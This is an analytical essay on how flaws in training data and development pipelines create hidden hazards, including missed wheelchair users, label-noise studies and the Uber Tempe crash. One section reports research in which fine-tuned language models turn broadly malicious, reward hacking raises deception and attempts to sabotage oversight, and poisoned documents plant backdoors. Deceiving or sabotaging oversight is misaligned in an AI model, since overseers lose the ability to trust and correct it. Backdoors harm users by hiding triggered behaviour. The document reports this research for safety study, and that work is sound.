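Suppose the company with the faulty labelling instruction tests its detector on 10,000 images, each showing one pedestrian. In 100 of them the pedestrian uses a wheelchair, so the labellers followed the instruction and drew no box. The detector finds everyone on foot but misses 60 of the wheelchair users.

| | People on foot | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 9,900 | 100 |
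| Boxes drawn by labellers | 9,900 | 0 |
| People the detector marks | 9,900 | 40 |
| Actual misses | 0 | 60 |
| Measured misses | 0 | 0 |
| Measured false alarms | 0 | 40 |

The scoring program counts a miss when a labelled person has no matching detection. Nobody labelled the wheelchair users, so it counts no misses. With 9,900 labelled pedestrians, the 3/*n* rule puts the miss rate below 0.03%. The real rate is 0.6%, about 20 times that limit, and for wheelchair users it is 60%.

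The 40 wheelchair users the detector does find count as false alarms. If the engineers try to remove these false alarms by making the detector more cautious about marking people, it will miss more wheelchair users and its score will improve.

A larger test would make the calculated bound less accurate. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, the detector would miss 600 wheelchair users, but the measured number would still be zero and the bound would fall tenfold to 0.003%. The actual miss rate would be 0.6%, which is 200 times the bound.

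Hiding the verification data from the developers does not help either. A separate team could collect independent images in a different city and keep them all secret, but it will also measure zero misses if it gives its labellers the same instruction. Butler and Finelli described a similar problem with redundant software. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, hoping that the versions will not all fail together, but Butler and Finelli found no adequate justification for assuming that the versions fail independently.

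Agreement between labellers is the weakest here of the checks that AMLAS suggests for label accuracy, because the labellers all follow the same instruction. An expert review works better if the expert asks whom the car must brake for rather than whether the labellers followed the instruction. The procedure for settling disagreements also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced a majority vote of three specialists with adjudication by the same specialists.

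The most direct remedy is to have someone who has not seen the original instruction write a new one from the safety requirement, and to relabel a small sample of the test images under it. If 1% of the images show wheelchair users, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule. Someone could also look at the 40 false alarms and see that they are people. This takes almost no effort, but it works only because the detector flagged wheelchair users whom the labels missed. If the detector had missed all 100 wheelchair users too, there would be no false alarms to look at.

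Testers can also establish what was in a scene without relying on a labeller. On a test track, they know a wheelchair user is in the road because they arranged the scene. On public roads, a laser scanner can record that something solid was at the crossing, regardless of how anyone labelled it.

### Equal on the test, different in use

Perfect labels would not solve the problem that D'Amour and colleagues found with their 50 classifiers. They call a development pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is set aside for testing. The test cannot distinguish between these models, so chance determines which one the developers get.

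On ordinary images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

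Guide words would not help reviewers find this fault, because nobody departed from the plan. Training needs a random seed, the number that determines its random choices, and no value of the seed is wrong. The fault is another reason to test each finished model, but it also shows that an ordinary held-out test is not enough.

Later work has found the same pattern in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recogniser with six different seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by 8.57 points on a different collection of speech, where the seed that had done best on the held-out recordings did worst. On a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between seeds, while the usual margin of error for a single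 model was 1.76 points wide. When Ginjala and colleagues roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied, the seed had less effect on the gaps between groups of speakers, but still had some.

A margin of error calculated from test images therefore applies only to the model that was tested. If the company retrains its detector, even with the same data and settings, it needs to repeat the tests that matter for safety. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) similarly argues that, in medical imaging, variation between random seeds increases the evidence needed to call one model better than another.

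An obvious response is to train many copies of a model from different random seeds and keep the best. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tried this for a property that engineers can prove, that small changes to an image do not alter the model's answer. Among models that read handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. The correlation was weak in at least one setting for models trained on the Mars Frost dataset, so the best copy on the first test could be ordinary on the second.

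### Better labels, smaller groups and monitoring

People who favour testing can reply that these are arguments for better tests. The National Academies want the verification team to be separate from the developers and to write its own data requirements. They also suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. That would help with the wheelchair case if one team wrote "anyone in the road" and another wrote "pedestrians", because somebody would have to ask about the difference. Agreement would be much weaker evidence of validity if every team started from the word "pedestrian".

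Reporting results by subgroup or situation reveals bad results that a good average can hide. The National Academies recommend building a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk, and setting a separate accuracy target for each. Targets should be stricter where an error could do more harm. Testers should also check for shortcuts. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, which a tester can expose by changing the background while keeping the animal the same.

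Subgroup tests need a lot of data, because the 3/*n* rule applies to each group separately. Even if the detector found all 100 wheelchair users in correctly labelled images, the company could conclude only that it misses fewer than 3% of them. Showing a miss rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent examples. The 503 wheelchair annotations in nuScenes would support a bound of 0.6% at best, and a weaker one if many of them show the same person. Staged tests and simulation can supply more examples, but the team then has to show that the examples resemble real streets.

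A tester who has never considered wheelchair users will not ask for their results separately. A guide-word study of the labelling instruction can help identify such overlooked groups, so it can improve the test even for a team that has no other interest in the model's history.

Monitoring in operation can catch what the tests missed. AMLAS calls for checks that inputs stay close to the training data and that the assumptions made during development still hold. The National Academies describe an "outer loop", in which engineers detect novel situations, collect data on them and retrain the model. But they warn that networks learn to represent only what their training task requires, and so may not distinguish a new kind of object from familiar ones. The wheelchair case is harder still, because wheelchair users did appear in the training images, as unlabelled background. A monitor that looks for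 unfamiliar inputs is therefore unlikely to flag them.

Monitoring a whole fleet also depends on good records. The American insurers' road-safety institute found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but its head said that current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026).

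Waiting for crashes would expose the public to the fault. AMLAS allows for a "shadow deployment", like that of the sepsis model, in which the model runs while another system or a person stays in control. If a driver brakes for a wheelchair user while the detector reports an empty road, the engineers have found a miss without relying on labels.

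## How far errors in data and training change a model's behaviour

A review of the pipeline is worth doing only if the faults it finds would have changed what the model does. Some faults change almost nothing. A model can learn to read handwritten digits even when nearly nine in ten of its training labels are wrong. But errors in fewer than one label in 200 can make a medical model miss a quarter of the images it should flag from one make of X-ray machine. The effect of errors depends mainly on whether they are scattered or recur for the same kind of case.

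### The arithmetic of wrong labels

Suppose labellers sort images into *K* classes and choose a wrong label at a rate *e*, spreading their mistakes evenly over the other *K* − 1 classes. Among the images of any one class, the true label has a share of 1 − *e* and each wrong label has a share of *e*/(*K* − 1). The true label stays the most common as long as

1 − *e* > *e*/(*K* − 1)

Multiplying both sides by *K* − 1 and collecting the terms in *e* gives

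*e* < (*K* − 1)/*K*

With ten classes and errors spread evenly among the wrong labels, a model can in principle learn the right labels as long as fewer than 90% of its training labels are wrong. If 80% are wrong, 20% of the cat pictures are still labelled "cat", while each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 9% of them. A model that picks the most common label for images that look alike will still be right about cats.

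*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that suitable neural networks can tolerate errors up to this limit. As the training data grows, their error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. Tests on two standard collections of small images agreed with the proof.

If labellers confuse each class with only one other class, the condition becomes 1 − *e* > *e*, which lowers the limit to 50% regardless of the number of classes.

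If every label for a group is wrong, the error rate *e* for that group is 100%. For example, if no wheelchair user is labelled with a bounding box, more images only give the model more evidence that wheelchair users are background. However, if wheelchair users made up 1% of pedestrians and the model could not tell them apart from the rest, only 1% of the labels for that appearance would be wrong, and the model would still detect them.

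Missing labels also have an effect on difficult images, because they turn pedestrians into background and never the reverse. Take a kind of dim, blurred shape that is really a pedestrian with probability *p*. If labellers miss a share *e* of pedestrians, only *p*(1 − *e*) of these shapes have boxes, so the model favours "pedestrian" only if

*p*(1 − *e*) > 1/2

A pedestrian detector trained on complete labels reports a person when a shape has more than a 50% chance of being a pedestrian. If 30% of the pedestrian labels are missing from the training data, that chance has to be above 71%. The detector still finds people in plain view, but it now ignores shapes that are pedestrians 60% of the time. Engineers who knew that labels were missing could compensate by lowering the confidence at which it reports a person.

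### Random errors need a lot of data to cancel out

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known early experiment on random errors. The researchers added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit. At 100 to one, only about 11 labels in 101 are right, compared with about 10 if every label were a guess. Their network still correctly identified 91% of the digits in a clean test set. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, another network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

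When the wrong labels were biased towards particular classes, the network coped about as well as it did with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. The limit is expected there because beyond that point the right label is no longer the most common.

This tolerance requires a lot of data. With ten random labels for each correct one, the digit reader needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty it needed 10,000. A team with a small dataset may have too few examples to get near the theoretical limit. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) trained a detector with labels for a tenth of KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. Randomly changing the class of 20% of the objects cut the detector's score from 47.16 to 35.91 out of 100.

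### Missing and distorted labels

Human labellers sometimes overlook pedestrians, especially those who are small or partly hidden, but rarely mislabel them as something else, such as a truck. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection with Sparsely Annotated Label*, imitated these omissions by deleting pedestrian boxes from the training data of two datasets that pair ordinary and thermal images. They deleted small boxes with a higher probability than large ones and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives the miss rate of an ordinary detector, averaged over a range of permitted false-alarm rates.

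| Training boxes deleted | Miss rate on KAIST | Miss rate on LLVIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58% | 6.01% |
| 30% | 13.89% | 11.87% |
| 50% | 19.27% | 14.25% |
| 70% | 31.87% | 17.77% |

Deleting 30% of the bounding boxes nearly doubled the miss rate, although this is well below the 50% limit. That limit applies to clear images and unlimited data, but many pedestrians in street scenes are hard to see, and there are few examples of them. Deleting boxes at random raised the miss rate slightly less than deleting mainly small ones (to 13.04% against 13.89% on KAIST).

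Lee and colleagues also compared missing labels with missing images. Training on a random tenth of the images, with all their labels, gave a miss rate of 12.68%, which was better than training on every image with 30% of the labels deleted. Leaving an image out avoids training the detector to ignore people whose boxes are missing. A company that doubts some of its labels may therefore do better to leave those images out. It can also try to repair the labels. Lee and colleagues' method, which adds likely pedestrians back to the labels during training, reduced the miss rate to 8.56%.

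Labels can also be in the wrong place. In *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction*, Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues (2026) studied a model that draws lane markings, road edges and crossings from a car's cameras. A carmaker could get cheap training labels by cutting them out of an existing map at the car's estimated position, but errors in that estimate would misplace the labels. They simulated an estimate that drifts by up to two metres and one degree before jumping back. The model scored 45.8 with clean labels, 43.1 with half of them distorted, and 38.9 with all of them distorted. Distorting the second half lowered the score more than distorting the first, presumably because the model had no clean examples left to learn from.

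A smoothly varying error of up to half a degree in direction had almost no effect, leaving the score at 45.7, but one of up to two metres in position cut it to 27.0.

In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. Their model outlines three structures in ultrasound images of the heart, and they had 500 images outlined by hand. In a share of the training labels, they left part of a structure unlabelled, moved its boundary, or merged it with its neighbour. Random errors could affect any structure, while systematic errors always affected the same structure in the same way or always shrank the boundaries.

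Random errors had little effect. Systematic errors did more harm, especially shifted boundaries and merged structures, although Islam and colleagues describe the model as strong with up to half of the labels affected. The arithmetic predicts that a model will stay strong up to that point if the errors all go one way.

One tested repair method replaces suspicious labels with the model's own predictions. When 12.5% of the labels had systematically shrunken boundaries, the replacements' overlap with the correct outlines was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.52. When half of the labels had the error, the overlap was only 0.54 because the model had learned the error.

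### Errors confined to one group

Most of these experiments report one overall score, which can hide large differences between groups. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), Stanley, Mehta and colleagues trained a model to sort breast X-rays into dense and non-dense tissue. The images came from machines by three manufacturers. For one manufacturer at a time, they changed the labels to "non-dense" on the images of 30% of the patients in the less dense of the two "dense" categories. They then tested the model against the original labels, which they assumed to be correct.

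| Manufacturer | Share of images | Dense images found, original training labels | Dense images found, faulty Fujifilm labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% |

With the faulty labels, the model missed a quarter of the dense Fujifilm images, about three times as many as before. Weighting the three rows by the number of dense images gives an overall rate of 90.9%, down from 91.5%, a drop so small that few engineers would investigate it.

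The model learned the error only for Fujifilm because it could tell the machines apart perfectly. Stanley and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random third of all images, which had nothing visible in common. This version had about twelve times as many wrong labels, but the group's rate fell only from 91.6% to 91.0%.

The model had become less likely to classify Fujifilm images as dense, much as missing boxes make a detector less likely to mark blurred shapes. Most dense Fujifilm images still had correct labels, so the model had not simply learned that they were non-dense. Its false alarms on Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%. Setting a lower threshold for Fujifilm machines might recover much of the loss, but only someone who had separated the results by manufacturer would think to do it.

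Stanley and colleagues normally set the threshold with correctly labelled images, which a hospital might not have. When the error affected Hologic, the largest group, and the images used to set the threshold had the same error, the model found only 51.8% of dense Hologic images. It found 89.8% with a threshold based on correct labels. Most of the harm in this case came from the threshold, so a review of only the training labels would miss it.

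*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment on several medical datasets in which 25% of one group's sick patients were marked as healthy. Models that could not easily tell the groups apart showed no significant loss of accuracy. The more easily a model could tell them apart, the more its accuracy fell for the mislabelled group.

This is a problem in the wheelchair case. A wheelchair is easy to distinguish from a pair of legs, so a detector can learn a separate rule for wheelchair users, and the faulty instruction makes all of their labels wrong, rather than 25% or 30%.

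### How many labels are wrong in practice

Experimenters choose how many errors to put in their data, so it matters how many errors real datasets contain. An early audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), used software to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. It estimated that, on average across the test sets, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. Correcting these labels did not change the ranking of the models.

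Driving datasets have more errors than that, depending on what counts as one. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had several people search a subset of KITTI for pedestrians, and found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels there were missing or inaccurate. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from four datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. Their loose count of errors includes objects of any size that probably belong to the class, while their strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the judges largely agreed. The table gives errors as a percentage of the original labels.

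| Dataset | Missing, loose count | Missing, strict count | Misplaced box, strict count | Wrong class, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

The loose figure for KITTI is misleading as an error rate because it includes objects in regions that the dataset's makers had marked "don't care". The strict figures are better evidence of mistakes. In those figures, misplaced boxes outnumber missing objects in three of the four datasets, which qualifies the paper's conclusion that missing objects are the main problem everywhere. Wrong classes are rare in both sets of figures, so the classic experiments with randomly changed classes imitate the least common kind of error.

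The relabelled data also shows that detectors learn the conventions of their labels. YOLOv8-L, a detector fine-tuned on KITTI, scored 74.7 against the original labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook all three detectors fine-tuned on KITTI. Part of this reversal comes from the "don't care" regions, where training did not reward the fine-tuned detectors for finding objects. These regions could still contain people whom a car has to avoid.

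Software finds only some of these errors. In the 2025 audit, even the best automatic methods missed up to 66% of them. In 2026, reviewing the general-purpose detector's most confident "false alarms" was the simplest method and worked best. On Cityscapes, it found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its suggestions were right.

Other errors come from the way sensors work. A rotating laser scanner takes about a tenth of a second to sweep the scene, during which a car at motorway speed moves three metres. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that labellers had often fitted boxes to laser points from the wrong moment. Some boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel, and faster objects had larger errors. The audit covered ten sequences from each of three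 datasets. For one of them, Argoverse 2, it used the sequences with the fastest traffic, so typical errors are probably smaller.

Adding random errors, similar in size to the real ones, to the Argoverse 2 validation labels lowered a leading detector's overall score from 23.0 to 18.7. That drop of 4.3 points is much larger than the detector's 0.3-point lead over its predecessor, which shows that the benchmark is sensitive to misplaced boxes. The test doesn't show how training on such labels would affect driving, because nobody retrained the detector and the real errors are systematic rather than random.

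Medical labels also have systematic errors. *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (2026) examined ImageCAS, a collection of scans with hand-drawn outlines of blood vessels, and found that the errors varied with a vessel's direction, size and brightness. Giving doubtful labels less weight in training improved the model's main score by only 1.4%, so most of these errors did little harm on average. The improvement may have been larger for the kinds of vessel with the worst labels.

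### Narrow training with broad effects

A language model has a much wider range of outputs than a detector, which can only mark things or fail to mark them, so faulty training data on one subject can change the model's behaviour on others. Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the code was secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

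The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards, but 6% on the 48 they had registered in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to other subjects. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than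 obviously wrong ones, and reviewers are less likely to notice them.

These datasets were deliberately bad. Latent hazards are more like ordinary mistakes, for which the evidence is weaker. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. Training on real coding tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating increased deception and attempts to sabotage oversight, but did not cause broad misalignment. A reward that can be earned by cheating resembles the fault in the emergency brake, whose developer left a goal out of the reward.

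Emergent misalignment is less universal than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and had them complete 240 neutral sentences. When one sentence began with a friend's betrayal, a model trained on secure code completed it by ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Only two of the 12 models were significantly worse after insecure code with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Three more were worse with one seed.

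In most cases, the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. The harm depended on the training settings as well as the data, so a reviewer who checked only one of them could have thought it acceptable.

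*Position* (2026), a critique of this research, questions whether the malicious content matters at all. It reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data about unusual tastes gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time for one dataset and 4.52% for another, counting only coherent answers. Earlier work had reported 4.01% for malicious code. Low rates like these are weak evidence that malicious content matters unless researchers also measure a harmless control, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with secure code.

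Researchers still disagree about why training on faulty data makes models misbehave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but says that the rival explanations rest on such different data and models that nobody can test them against each other. The type of misbehaviour also depends on the fault in the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things.

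### Faults that a data inspection would miss

A careful programmer could find security holes in code used as training data, but data can also change a model's behaviour without containing any visible flaw. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues told one model, the "teacher", that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the "student", on those numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the student sometimes picked up the obsession, even though the numbers never mentioned cats.

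*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found that its strength varied with the trait, the task and the model. One model, Ministral, did not show it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and that training on the teacher's output pushes the student in that direction. Models from different families have different internal directions, so a trait passes less reliably between them.

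Developers commonly train models on the output of other models. These results mean that developers cannot judge such data by reading it, so they need a record of which model produced it and what was wrong with that model. SCSC calls this traceability.

Attackers can also plant faults in training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words). The number of malicious documents needed for a successful attack stayed nearly the same across these model and dataset sizes.

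This is consistent with the tolerance for random errors. Random errors compete with correct labels for the same images, so their effect depends on their share of the data. Ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them does not contradict the malicious ones. The trigger defines a small group whose examples are all wrong, like the wheelchair users in the street images. Poisoning is deliberate, but an accidental error that recurs in a small, recognisable group could survive in a large dataset for the same reason.

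### Absorbed, visible and hidden errors

The experiments suggest sorting deviations by what happens to the model and its average score.

| Effect | Deviation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model absorbs the error | Random wrong labels in a large dataset | Rolnick and colleagues |
| | Wrong labels in a group that the model cannot recognise | Stanley and colleagues |
| The average gets visibly worse | Random wrong labels in a small dataset | *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* |
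| | Many missing pedestrian boxes | Lee and colleagues |
| | Map labels shifted by a drifting position | Blumberg and colleagues |
| The average stays high but the model does harm | Wrong labels for one make of X-ray machine | Stanley and colleagues |
| | Insecure code or bad advice in fine-tuning, for some models | Schreiber and Goldstein; Wang and colleagues |
| | Malicious documents that plant a backdoor | Souly and colleagues |

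The same error can belong in different parts of the table under different conditions. Missing boxes made the average visibly worse in Lee and colleagues' study because the test labels were complete, but a company whose test labels have the same gaps would see little change. More data can cause a random error that was visible to be absorbed, but it does not help when all the labels for a recognisable group are wrong.

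The most important errors for a study of latent hazards are those that make a model worse for one group but leave its average test score high. Such an error can pass the tests and stay in every copy of the model until somebody from that group depends on the model. An error that doesn't change the model's behaviour hurts nobody, and if an error lowers the average score, engineers who notice the drop can look for the cause before they release the model.

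Such errors are also easy to overlook in an audit that counts mistakes. The faulty Fujifilm labels covered roughly 680 of 192,090 images, or 0.35%, about a tenth of the average error rate that the 2021 audit found in popular test sets, and a dataset with so few errors would look unusually clean. An auditor is more likely to find them by sorting the labels by machine, place or kind of person and checking a sample from each group, including the small ones.

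## Accidents and failures traced to development

A researcher who plants wrong labels in a dataset can retrain the model without them and compare the results. Accident investigators cannot rerun a crash, so they have to work out whether it would have happened without a particular fault. If it would not have, the fault is a cause under the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but for" test.

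If an accident needs three things to go wrong, correcting any one of them would have prevented it, so all three pass the test of whether the accident would have been avoided without them. The result also depends on what the investigator imagines in place of the fault. For example, an investigator could compare a self-driving car with an attentive human driver or with the same car at a lower speed.

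### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the impact from data the car recorded.

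The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road. The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, and the software tracked an object in the road from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
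| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along that lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified the woman walking across the road as a pedestrian. That alone need not have been fatal, because a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. But the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object, and it discarded the earlier positions whenever the classification changed. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. For more than three seconds,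 it therefore predicted that the woman would either stay still or move along the next lane, and in both cases stay out of the car's path.

Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

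With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer to the right around the woman. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. The software then registered an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually. It hit the woman at 39 mph.

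Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only to somewhere between 30 and 35 mph. When the delay began, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The local police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres if the full force came on at once. But Uber had limited its software to 0.71 g and to a slow build-up of force. Uber later removed the delay, quadrupled the permitted rate of build-up, and let the software brake hard even when it could only make a collision less severe.

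#### The operator and the stated cause

Uber relied mainly on the operator to prevent a collision like this one. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. Instead, her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

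The stated probable cause is that the operator failed to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. The stated contributing factors include Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors are that the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

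#### What came from data and what people programmed

Only one of the technical faults looks like something a model learned.

| Fault | Likely origin | What Uber changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The classification kept changing | Learned from data, at least in part | How the software combines its sensors |
| The software discarded earlier positions | Programmed | It keeps them after a new classification |
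| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Programmed | Such a crossing is a possible goal |
| The software suppressed braking for a second | Programmed | No delay |
| Volvo's own automatic braking was off | Decided | It stays on during tests |
| The car had one operator instead of two | Decided | Two operators |

Too few training images of people pushing bicycles, or inconsistent labels for such people, could explain the changing classifications. The NTSB traces the classifications no further than the software's output, so there is no direct evidence for either explanation. In one passage, the investigators link the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the missing crosswalk, which would suggest a programmed assumption about where pedestrians can be. In another, they attribute it to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Who could fix the problem depends on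 its cause, since a programmer could correct an assumption about crosswalks but the data team would have to fill a gap in the training examples.

The faults in predicting paths fit the idea of a latent hazard better, although they came from ordinary programming. They had no effect until a woman crossed away from a crosswalk and the classifier failed to classify her consistently. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company knew that people crossed in such places, because its operators regularly met them and practised with motorised dummies in training. The designers of the path prediction had not planned for jaywalkers, even though the people who trained the operators had. This is the kind of missing feedback that analysts look for when they treat development as a control structure.

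#### Would she have lived?

Volvo simulated what its automatic braking would have done if Uber had left it on. It tried 20 variations of the woman's movement, and the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, restaged the crash on a track with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

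Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. This version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that faults in the earlier software were a cause of her death, but Uber had changed several things by then, and the simulation does not separate their effects. Nobody has published a simulation in which the only change was that the software kept her earlier positions.

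The pedestrian would probably have lived if the operator had watched the road, if Volvo's braking had been on, or if the software had predicted her path. This counterfactual test gives no reason to rank the three failures, since all of them pass it. Naming the operator's distraction as the probable cause and the rest as contributing factors is therefore a judgement about their importance.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

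Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals to let children on or off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin.

The company recalled the software of 3,067 cars that December. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on, which the feature had not caused before. Much as with the Mars Polar Lander, the danger came from how two parts of the design interacted.

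The change had no visible effect until cars running the new release encountered stopped buses in traffic. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, shortly after it had sent the release to most of its cars. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such cases, and they had updated every car by 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The main remaining safeguard was that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Testing the release with stopped buses before sending it out would have been another safeguard, but the recall report does not describe Waymo's tests.

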